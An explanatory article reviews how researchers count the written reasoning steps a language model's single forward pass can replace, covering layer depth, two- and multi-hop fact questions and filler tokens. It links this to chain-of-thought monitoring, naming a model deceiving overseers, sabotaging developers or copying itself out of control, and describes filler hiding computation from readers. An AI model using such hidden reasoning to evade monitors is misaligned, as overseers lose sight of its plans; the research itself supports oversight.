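# Counting the written reasoning steps that one forward pass can replace

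## What it means to count reasoning steps inside a forward pass

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers a hard question, and researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought (CoT). A model can also answer immediately, and this no-CoT answer is sometimes right even when a person would need several lines of working. Any reasoning behind a no-CoT answer is called latent reasoning, because it takes place in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than in text. One way to measure how much latent reasoning a model can do is to count the written steps that the immediate answer replaced.

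### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. The model first turns each input token into a list of numbers, which every layer then updates. Within a layer, an attention step first mixes into each position some information from that position and all earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and outputs one token. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. To get the next token, the model adds the new token to its input and runs again.

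Designers fix the number of layers before training, and a standard transformer uses the same number for easy and hard questions. Within a pass, information moves only upwards, from one layer to the next. Suppose a 50-layer model reaches an intermediate result at layer 40 and needs another 20 layers to get from there to the answer. That takes 60 layers, so the model can't finish in one pass. If it writes the intermediate result down, the next pass receives it at layer 1 and can use all 50 layers to work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory because it is the only route by which information gets from a later layer back to an earlier one.

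A transformer carries more than text from one forward pass to the next. It also stores intermediate values from earlier positions, and later passes use them. Attention spans any distance in a single layer, so a value from token 100 at layer 10 is available to token 500 at layer 11. The number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another, whatever the distance in the text between them. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) is therefore too strict when it concludes that, in a 50-layer model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning, anything computed before the 450th token must go into text if it is to affect the last one.

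A written token can also carry far less information than a model's internal state. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a typical internal state of 2,560 numbers at about 41,000 bits, or about 2,700 times as much. These are capacities, not measurements of what a model actually passes along. When a model writes a token, it compresses its current state into very little information but gets another pass through its layers.

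### Serial and parallel computation

Whether a fresh run helps depends on the problem. A serial step cannot begin until the previous step has finished. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a machine can do them in three rounds by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Arike makes the same point with two functions. Multiplying a number by *a* and then by *b* can be done as one multiplication by *ab*, which a machine can work out in advance, but taking the sine of *x*² requires squaring *x* first.

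Complexity theorists measure the serial part of a computation by its circuit depth. They break the computation into elementary operations, arrange these so that the longest path from input to output is as short as possible, and take the length of that path. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that with one processor for every operation, the running time would be proportional to this depth. Depth therefore measures the serial work that remains even with unlimited processors. Their opaque serial depth applies the idea to the longest computation an architecture allows without a readable step in between. They also note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve a standard formal version of planning, in which an agent must choose a sequence of actions whose effects are partly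 random.

Li and colleagues proved that the number of layers bounds the number of serial computations a transformer can perform without a chain of thought, and that writing *T* steps raises the bound to *T*. In their experiments, transformers needed very few layers to learn addition modulo a small number, a task that parallelises well. They needed many layers to learn to compose permutations, square a number repeatedly or evaluate a logic circuit, or could not learn the task at all. With written steps, they learned all three tasks with only a few layers.

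He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, add that a longer input does not help with serial work. More tokens in the prompt make the computation wider but not deeper. The same is true of filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, which have no content and only give the model more positions to compute on.

Theorems like these describe what happens as problems grow without limit. They don't establish how many steps a particular model with a given number of layers can manage, so that has to be tested. He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to multiply a sequence of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members. The group is equivalent to the rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself, so the task amounts to applying one rotation after another and naming the result. The written solution takes one step per rotation. Without writing any steps, models with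 two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, models with four layers about 30, and models with eight layers about 110. In the smaller models, this number did not change as the input grew longer.

Those counts are far larger than the number of layers. This is possible because rotations can be grouped, so a model can combine neighbouring pairs at the same time and then combine the results, as with the eight numbers above. The number of written steps a forward pass replaces can therefore be much larger than the number of serial steps it performs.

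*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses two exceptions to the limit of a fixed stack. Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times within a pass, and latent-reasoning models feed an internal state back to the first layer in place of a token. In both, depth grows with each repetition. Training an ordinary model to fold several steps of its chain into one pass adds no depth, because the stack stays the same. Arike interprets such training as teaching a model to use its existing capacity better. Sheffield and colleagues also found that the depth of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, has grown only slowly in recent years. A model may therefore replace more written steps than its predecessor did without being much deeper.

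### Why anyone wants the unit

The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist described the idea behind the unit in a reply to Arike's post, writing that there are presumably sequential problems that GPT-4 can solve in one forward pass but that GPT-3.5, its smaller predecessor, could solve only by writing out the steps. If so, the written steps the weaker model needed are a natural measure of what the stronger model does silently. Unlike an accuracy score alone, this measure gives an amount of reasoning, such as "four steps' worth."

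The commenter only presumed this, but a measurement by He and colleagues fits it. They took four open-weight reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, replaced each model's written reasoning with filler, and asked for answers to the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. The models still got between 13% and 33% right, and the largest did best. This is loose evidence, since the largest model came from a different family from the other three, and a bigger model may simply remember more. With its written reasoning intact, each model scored 52 to 60 percentage points higher, whatever its size. That agrees with another of nostalgebraist's remarks, that people did not use less chain of thought once models improved, because they moved on to harder problems.

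The count matters most for judging whether a model could plan to deceive its overseers without writing the plan down. Korbak and colleagues argue that many of the gravest harms, such as a model sabotaging its developers' work or copying itself out of their control, probably require extended planning. They also argue that in a transformer a long enough plan has to pass through the chain of thought, where a monitor can look for it. The more steps a model can take in one pass, the longer a plan it can make without writing it down, although they leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

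### The measure

Take a task whose problems come in different lengths, so that the usual written solution takes *n* steps. Give a model many problems of each length, require an immediate answer, and record the share it gets right. Then choose a success rate *q*. The count is

N(model, task, *q*) = the largest *n* at which no-CoT accuracy is at least *q*,

with N = 0 if the model falls short even on one-step problems.

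An invented example shows how this behaves. The task is a table of ten letters in which each letter points to another. The question names a starting letter and asks where one ends up after *n* moves, and the usual written solution puts down one letter per move. Suppose a model that answers at once scores as follows:

| Steps in the written solution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT accuracy | 96% | 82% | 55% | 14% |

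For the same model, the count is 1 at *q* = 0.9, 2 at *q* = 0.8, and 3 at *q* = 0.5. At *q* = 0.1 the measure breaks down, because guessing one of the ten letters at random scores about 10%, which would meet the threshold at any length.

The choice of *q* can even reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a second model scores 88%, 81%, 70% and 12%. At *q* = 0.9 the first model leads by 1 to 0, but at *q* = 0.6 the second leads by 3 to 2. Readers can't see this from a single published N, so the whole row of accuracies is more useful.

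Accuracy can also fall with length because individual steps are unreliable. If a model got each move right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its accuracy at *n* moves would be 0.9 to the power *n*. It would meet the *q* = 0.5 threshold up to six moves and the *q* = 0.9 threshold at only one, even with no limit on depth. N therefore doesn't distinguish unreliable steps from missing layers. Using N also assumes that longer problems are harder. A model that scored 40% at three steps and 60% at four would have N = 4 at *q* = 0.5, which would suggest that it could solve the four-step problems by memory, guessing or parallel computation without doing each step.

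### What a count has to fix

Researchers have not settled on a name for this quantity. "Step equivalent" is a convenient label for a family of measures that differ in almost every detail. He et al. describe the prefix that a model can track. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) define a "latent planning capacity" in *The Depth Ceiling*. Arike asks for the largest number of serial steps that an architecture permits, which is an upper limit on performance that can be found without testing any model. Anyone who reports one of these measures has to specify at least the task, the success rate, what counts as one step, and how the model was prompted and trained.

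Xu and colleagues use a lenient threshold for success. Their task is a star-shaped graph in which several branches of equal length leave a central point. The question names the end of one branch, and the model must name the first node on that branch. The model succeeds if it beats random guessing on at least one of five settings for the number of branches, by a margin that guessing would produce less than once in 100,000 trials. A model can meet this threshold while giving the wrong answer most of the time.

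They count each node of the branch as one step, so a branch of five nodes has five steps. Tracing back from the last node to the first takes only four moves, so counting moves instead would lower every result by one. The number of steps in the "usual written solution" to an ordinary problem is also ambiguous, since one person may write a two-digit multiplication in one line and another in four. A written step usually takes several tokens, each produced by its own forward pass, so a no-CoT answer that replaces three steps may replace thirty passes.

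The count also depends on prompting and training. Xu and colleagues trained language models on paths of a single length, with feedback only on the final answer. The best of them learned paths of up to five steps, and models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet models trained on five-step paths solved paths of up to eight steps in testing. GPT-5.4, which outsiders could not train, reached seven steps with only worked examples in its prompt. Five and eight are both correct counts for the same kind of model on the same task, since five is the longest path it learned in training and eight is the longest it could then solve. Eight is the count to use when the concern is what a finished model can work out unseen.

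## Two-fact questions and remembered answers

A chain of reasoning needs at least two hops to involve any serial work. One example is the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" Someone who doesn't know the answer looks up the year, 1984, and then the host of the 1984 Games, the United States. Researchers call an unstated middle term like 1984 a bridge entity, or bridge. A model that immediately answers "the United States" seems to have replaced two written steps.

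The model may have taken neither step. Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many training documents. A model that has learned to associate the two can answer correctly without using the year. A model can also ignore her name and choose the United States because it is a common answer to questions about countries. In both cases, it would be wrong to count two steps even though the answer is correct.

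### Questions whose ends never appeared together

For *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a set of questions meant to exclude both shortcuts. They drew their facts from Wikidata, a public database of links between people, places and things. They chose pairs of facts that are each well known but that few texts would combine, and avoided answers with few possible values, such as blood types. They dropped a question if another well-known fact led to the same answer, as Johansson's country of birth does in the example above. They also dropped questions in which a name revealed the bridge, as "University of Washington" does when the bridge is the university's country.

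About 100,000 questions remained. Yang and colleagues then searched roughly 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and discarded any question whose first term and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their names. This left 7,232 questions, each with a city, a country, a university or a year as the bridge. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so the six collections only approximate what those models learned from. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked for the same pairs on the web through Google Search, and the strongest results still held.

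To catch guesses, they gave each model the question again with the name replaced by "the person" or "the year". If the model still answered correctly, they excluded that question for that model. They also excluded replies that listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge. They scored only the questions for which the model could recall each fact separately, so that a wrong answer could not come from a missing fact.

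The study covered 41 models. Without written reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 8.4% of the questions left after its filtering, and GPT-4o answered 7.6% of its own set. With written reasoning, GPT-4o reached 92.8%. On an unfiltered comparison set with the same mix of question types, models scored about three times as high on average as on the filtered set. Part of that gap may be a side effect of the document search used for filtering. Famous people appear in documents with almost everything, so the remaining questions probably concern more obscure people, and models may know those facts less firmly.

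Scores also differed greatly by type of bridge. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. Year questions make up 6,975 of the 7,232, so the overall scores are close to the year scores. The country scores come from at most 166 questions. At a success rate of 0.5, GPT-4o's N is at least two when the bridge is a country and one when it is a year.

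Yang and colleagues suspect that models see facts about countries together, or already combined, more often during training. They found some support for a difference inside Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They copied the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into a different prompt and checked whether the model then named the bridge. It did so more often when the bridge was a country than when it was a year.

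The cleanest evidence in the study comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published all its training text in order. This let Yang and colleagues confirm that a question's starting subject and its final answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They examined 557 saved versions from different points in training. For 110 questions, the model knew both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these combined questions correctly at some point. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the single facts before it began to answer the combined question, as one would expect from a model that joins two facts.

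These scores are for models from 2024. Among those models, size helped only a little, with GPT-4o beating the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points on the questions they shared. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open-weight models, which answered between 37% and 64% of two-fact questions from memory. However, that test used different questions and did not search training text for shared documents.

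### Invented facts

Searching documents makes a remembered answer less likely but cannot rule it out when the training data is secret. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts, so no earlier document could contain the answers. They taught these facts to existing models by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.

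Balesni and colleagues made up 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 of the chains, the training data included both single facts and the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", once with written reasoning and once with an immediate answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers tested the models on the combined questions. They wrote each question and answer in 30 different wordings, because earlier work suggested that varied wording helps a model learn the fact itself rather than a particular sentence. This came to 68,580 training examples.

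Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on the new combined questions when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they scored no better than chance. For the two open-weight models, the researchers also measured the loss, a number that falls as a model gives the correct answer more probability. The loss was about as high as for answers shuffled at random among the questions, so the models did not favour the right city even slightly. Removing the examples of combined questions from the training data did not change this result.

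One possible explanation is the order of the layers. If a model stores "Russ is married to Hay" in a later layer than "Hay was born in Showing", it finds Hay too late in the pass to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so layer order alone would predict accuracy near 50% rather than chance. They still tested this explanation on Llama 3 by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy on the combined questions stayed near chance. They then added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge internally at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training chains but not for new ones, and it still failed the combined questions.

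Llama 3 did better when Balesni and colleagues always put both facts about a couple in the same training document, with the marriage first. It then answered some of the combined questions correctly without written reasoning. Extra sentences about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. When facts about three other couples separated the two facts, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still better than chance.

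Success on this variant is weak evidence of a hop. Balesni and colleagues point out that a document containing both Russ and Showing can teach a model to connect them directly, the same memory shortcut that Yang and colleagues tried to filter out. Even with three other couples in the document, a model that learned only which cities appeared alongside Russ would be right one time in four, far more often than by guessing among all the cities in the test.

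Another variant used no fine-tuning and put the facts about 11 couples in the prompt in random order. Llama 3 again answered some questions correctly. The model didn't need to retrieve anything from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because attention could reach both facts in the text. Models can still fail in this setting. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes newly trained models with 8 billion parameters that had to follow one link between two people in a short prompt and then report a birth year. They scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first.

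### One invented fact and one real one

The strongest positive result came from mixing invented and real facts. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on statements linking fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". The model could already answer questions about Scala, such as who created it. They made 17 sets of about 20 such statements and asked 63 kinds of question that combined an invented fact with a real one, such as what year Nadia's favourite language was released.

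The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and knew about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without written reasoning. That is roughly a third of the highest score it could reach, since it could hardly be expected to answer a combined question without knowing the real fact. The loss was also well below the loss for randomly shuffled answers.

A success like this is good evidence of a real hop because neither shortcut can explain it. No text connected Nadia with the creator of Scala, so the model could not have remembered the answer. Guessing from the question's wording would work no better for Nadia than for any other fictional person in the set, and the comparison with shuffled answers accounts for such guessing. The only remaining connection between Nadia and the answer goes through Scala. But a score of 20% is below the 0.5 success rate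 required to count as two steps, so a model can sometimes make a two-step inference in a single pass and still have N = 1 on that task.

A failure on invented facts is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model can't join two facts in a single pass, or only that fine-tuning stored the facts in a form that the model can't join. In ordinary training, a model sees a country or a programming language in thousands of contexts, but in the experiment with couples, each spouse appeared in two facts and at most one combined question. Balesni and colleagues found the contrast between their results surprising, and differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing didn't explain it. They suggest that a model learns Hay as an output when it is trained on "Russ is married to Hay" and as an input when it is trained on "Hay was born in Showing", and that the two internal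 representations may not match. Writing the name out solves this, because the model then reads "Hay" as an ordinary input.

Later work supports this idea. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) studies models that learn only artificial facts. A small change to the training data, adding examples that map each bridge to itself, let these models combine facts they had only learned separately.

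Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked for the mismatch in larger models. Shi taught models a false new fact about a real person, such as a different citizenship, and asked for the head of state of that person's country of citizenship. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could output the new country. But in the layers where the second lookup reads the internal state at the phrase "the country of citizenship of" that person, that state was no closer to the new country than before. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing only that state with the original model's state at the new country's name raised accuracy from between 21% and 28% to about 54%. Using the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

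Shi also developed a form of fine-tuning that pushes the internal state towards this target during training, and tested it on the mix of invented and real facts from Balesni and colleagues. Llama 3 8B scored 17% after ordinary fine-tuning, close to the original 20%, and 49% after the new method. The model scored 67% when the question named the bridge outright. The score thus depends on how training stored the facts, and the original result understated what the model could do in one pass. Both of these tests paired a new first fact with a second fact that the model already knew, so they don't show whether the method would also raise scores on pairs of invented facts.

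### Learning a fact twice

A more basic explanation is that a transformer may need two copies of a fact to use it as either the first or the second step of a question. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so a model that looks up Bob's boss in its lower layers can't return to them to look up the boss's best friend. It needs another copy of that second fact in a higher layer.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring how much small transformers can hold. With *N* people and *R* relations, each fact picks one person out of *N*, which takes log₂ *N* bits. The three ways of answering every two-relation question then need different amounts of storage:

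| What the model stores | Bits needed | With 1,000 people and 17 relations |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used twice | *N* × *R* × log₂ *N* | about 170,000 |
| Two copies of each fact | 2 × *N* × *R* × log₂ *N* | about 340,000 |
| A separate answer to every combined question | *N* × *R*² × log₂ *N* | about 2.9 million |

Earlier research had found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented profiles of up to 250,000 people and checked which row matched the models' limits. Without written reasoning, two copies fitted far better than the alternatives. With written reasoning, the results were consistent with one copy, since the model can write the boss's name and use the same copy again in the next pass. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models stored only about 1.6 bits per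 parameter on single facts and the researchers found no clear signal of the bridge in the models' activations.

Their tests on unseen questions supported the same conclusion. Every fact appeared in training as a single question, but the model could use a fact in the first position of a combined question only if it had seen that fact in the first position of another combined question. The same was true of the second position.

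Other researchers agree about the second position but not the first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch and found that, after long training, it began to use facts in the first position that it had only seen alone, but it never did so in the second. They attribute this to training on single facts, where the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers learn only to pass it on to the output, not to look up facts. This fits the success with Nadia and Scala, where the new fact came first and a fact from the model's original training came second.

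Training a model on text that combines facts helps only with questions about the people in that text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For them, accuracy on combined questions kept out of fine-tuning reached 76%. For people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies, it stayed at 1% to 2% under all nine training recipes, although in the best case the models knew 97% of the single facts. Text that always named the friend did not help on its own. The models had to see combined facts without the friend's name, as in the test questions.

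If the problem is that a model needs two copies of each fact, a model that runs the same layers twice should need only one. Zhang and colleagues found that such a looped transformer did learn to use facts in both positions. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that looping alone was not enough on a dataset with fewer combined examples. Neither a looped model nor an ordinary eight-layer one answered more than 1.2% of the questions correctly when the bridge had never served as a bridge in training. The paper's own looped design, which passes the bridge to the second run as an input token, answered nearly all of them when training scored only the answers. When training scored every token, as it does for real language models, only some versions of the design learned the skill, and their accuracy later declined.

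All of these models are small, and they learned from invented worlds much simpler than ordinary text. If large models have a similar limitation, they could use a fact in the second position only if their training text had led them to store it there. This is probably more common for facts about countries than for facts about particular years, which would fit the gap between 80% and 6% that Yang and colleagues found.

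## Chains of two, three and four known facts

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that most language models of 2024 could not answer questions that joined two facts through a year when they had to answer immediately. It also reports that by the start of 2026, one model could answer more than half of the two-fact questions and about a third of the three-fact questions in a set that joins facts through numbers. Greenblatt used facts that models learn in ordinary training because models seem to handle invented facts differently, as Balesni and colleagues had found.

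### How the questions are built

A typical question begins with a number that the model has to recall, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death or a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the person who won a certain Nobel Prize or Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number. Further lookups can follow, from a state to its motto or from a prize winner to the day of the month they were born. Some results are numbers too, so the chain can continue.

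Greenblatt asks people not to post his questions publicly, to keep them out of training data, so the example here is a similar question that isn't from his set. "Which city hosted the Summer Olympics in the year 1900 plus the number of keys on a piano?" takes two hops, from the piano to 88 and from 1988 to Seoul. Adding 1900 isn't a hop because only lookups count. Asking which river flows through that city adds a third hop, to the Han, and asking which sea the river reaches adds a fourth, to the Yellow Sea.

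Numbers are useful as bridges because they connect things that few documents mention together, such as pianos and the Han River. Yang and colleagues had searched billions of documents for such overlaps, whereas Greenblatt relied on choosing unrelated facts. Greenblatt's method gives a weaker guarantee against overlap, but it doesn't require a copy of the training data.

To limit guessing, he chose question types with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He applied the same rule to each chain's intermediate values. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model that he presumed was decent at guessing, scored very low even on two-hop questions.

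Greenblatt also tried to make sure that every hop required recalling a fact, so he tried to avoid phrases like "the first man on the Moon." That phrase is so common that a model may treat it as Neil Armstrong's name, and a question that uses it to ask for his birthday would then need one lookup instead of two. Greenblatt also never used the same kind of lookup twice in one question, since asking which element has the atomic number of gold requires no knowledge of atomic numbers.

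Wrong answers could still come from missing facts, so he tested Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger Anthropic model, on the individual facts. It got 99.7% of single lookups right. With written reasoning, it got 96.8% of chained questions right, and more than 95% at every chain length. The question set's main weakness is limited variety, because all the questions follow a moderate number of templates.

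### Keeping written reasoning out

Models had to reply with the answer alone. Greenblatt ignored a few stock openings such as "The answer is", which models almost never used, and marked a reply wrong if any other words came before the answer.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was harder to test because users can't turn off its reasoning. He reached it through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, and wrote the opening of the reply himself so that the model would go straight to the answer. He also put 20 examples in the prompt, which greatly reduced how often Gemini models reasoned before answering, and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. This unusual setup may have lowered the model's score, but the score could also be too high if the model sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter didn't return the reasoning.

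Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate at slightly less than 10%. He had limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit made no substantial difference. Gemini 3 Pro also scored near chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 scores above 95% at every chain length when it reasons in writing, so Gemini 3 Pro should have scored close to 20% on the four-hop questions if it had used hidden reasoning on a fifth of them.

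### Scores by number of hops

The highest scores came with filler tokens between the question and the answer, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 got 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four hops. At a success rate of 0.5, Gemini 3 Pro therefore has N = 2 with filler and N = 1 without it, while Opus 4 has N = 1 either way.

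The score falls more at four hops than unreliable steps alone would predict. With filler, adding a third hop cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 60% to 34%. If a fourth hop had cut it by the same proportion, the score would have been about 19%, well above chance. Something else probably limits the model, such as the number of layers left for the last lookup.

Newer models did not always do better on this test. Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5, and one guess, given in reply to a reader who asked why, is that Opus 4.5 may be a smaller model, since it costs a third as much. That would make sense if the scores depend on how many facts a model has stored and how firmly. Greenblatt compared ten three-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right with ten that it got wrong and saw no strong pattern.

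### Filler tokens and repeated questions

One reader took the 60% to be a score without filler and objected that the post mentioned the filler only later. Greenblatt replied that the model still answers in a single forward pass, because the filler is fixed input that the model doesn't write. He put the higher number first because he considers it more relevant to the risk from misaligned models, which will usually have plenty of other tokens to compute on.

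Greenblatt (2025) had already studied the effect of filler and repeated problems on mathematics in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, which gave models 907 mostly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer. Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right. Counting to 300 after the problem raised this to 51.0%, and stating the problem five times raised it to 51.2%. The kind of filler hardly mattered, since dots gave 50% and 300 words of meaningless placeholder text gave 51%.

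A commenter suggested that describing the filler as extra space to process the problem might have raised scores merely by signalling that a correct answer was expected. To test this, Greenblatt reran Opus 4.5 with different prompts. The model scored 50.4% when the prompt didn't explain the filler and 51.1% when the prompt described it as a distraction. When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, the model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with no filler or mention of it. The gain therefore comes from the filler tokens themselves.

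GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing measurable from filler or repeats, and the earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3. Too much filler can also lower accuracy. On generated arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 rose from 46.8% to 58.7% with a count to 100 but reached only 55.5% with a count to 1,000. On the same problems, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with a count to 100, although stating each problem ten times raised it to 68.3%. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because Gemini models reason much more often at some filler settings and Greenblatt counts those replies as wrong.

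Greenblatt points out that filler helps even on quite serial problems, although it adds no layers. The extra positions may give a model several attempts at each lookup. Repeating the question also lets the model process the opening words with the whole question available, which is impossible in the first copy because attention cannot use later tokens.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens at the filler positions inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task required the model to recall a name and give one of its letters, such as the last letter of the capital of a given region. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect, since those positions can't use a question that comes after them.

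In another task, the models had to recall two numbers and add them. Brauer and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer and position into the token it most resembled. In DeepSeek V3, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second appeared later. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had done both lookups and failed at the addition that depended on them.

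To check that the models use this information, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that each added a recalled fact to the same given number. They copied the stored values at the filler positions from the first question into the second. In DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible output tokens, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

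When DeepSeek V3 solved a short system of equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another at increasing depth, all at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order of depth but were spread over many positions. This supports the view that filler makes the computation wider and leaves its depth unchanged. Even so, filler raised accuracy on the equations from 31% to 61%.

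A model can also supply its own filler. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, some examples and told it not to reason in words. It wrote filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler. A person reading the output would see only a count, but the researchers recovered the intermediate values from the activations in most cases without being told what to look for.

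### Familiar facts and lookup tables

The count also depends on which facts make up the chain. Greenblatt made a smaller two-hop set that kept only the facts he expected models to recall most readily, and asked only for states by order of joining the Union and elements by atomic number. With filler, Opus 4 scored 52% on this set, up from 31% on the larger one, which raises its N from 1 to 2 at a success rate of 0.5. The architecture, prompt format and number of hops were the same. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests this is because Gemini 3 Pro is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the smaller set left out.

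He then removed the need for memory by giving Opus 4.5 a table of every possible entry for each hop, such as a list of years with the prize winner for each, so the model only had to match text. When he repeated the problem and the tables, it got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. At a success rate of 0.75, its N on this task is at least 4.

The same model was near chance on four hops from memory, even though it has enough layers for a chain of four, at least when the facts are in the text. Recalling a fact may take more layers than finding it in a table. A model may also store a fact only in layers too early for the later hops, a problem Johnston and colleagues found in small transformers.

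While processing the second copy of the tables, the model can also match each row to its counterpart in the next table before starting on the chain. If Opus 4.5 does this, it joins several hops in parallel and needs fewer than four serial steps for the four lookups.

### Adding facts instead of chaining them

Greenblatt also asked models to recall facts independently and add them, to separate the difficulty of chaining facts from that of recalling several. One such question, again not from his set, would be the number of cards in a standard pack plus the number of letters in the Greek alphabet. A written solution takes three steps (52, 24 and 76), but the two lookups can happen at the same time, so only the addition depends on earlier steps.

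Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of these two-fact sums right with filler and 86.7% without it. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% when the prompt stated the question five times. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which in the invented example is osmium. Gemini 3 Pro got only 36.0% of these questions right, and Opus 4.5 got 7.3%.

The extra step is easy by itself, since Opus 4.5 almost never misses a single lookup. The harder questions also left out atomic numbers as starting facts, but this probably explains little of the drop in accuracy, because on the easier sums, questions that paired an atomic number with an age at death were about as hard as the rest. Most of the drop must come from having to look something up after computing the sum.

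The result depends heavily on what counts as a step. Recalling two facts and adding them takes three written steps, and so does a three-hop chain, yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% on the sums and 34% on the chains. Counting only serial steps, which must be done one after another, gives a better match in one case. Recalling, adding and then naming an element takes three serial steps, and the model's 36% on that task is close to its 34% on three-hop chains. The match is poor for two serial steps, where the model scored 89% on sums and 60% on two-hop chains. Adding two small numbers is probably easier for the model than using a recalled number to find another fact.

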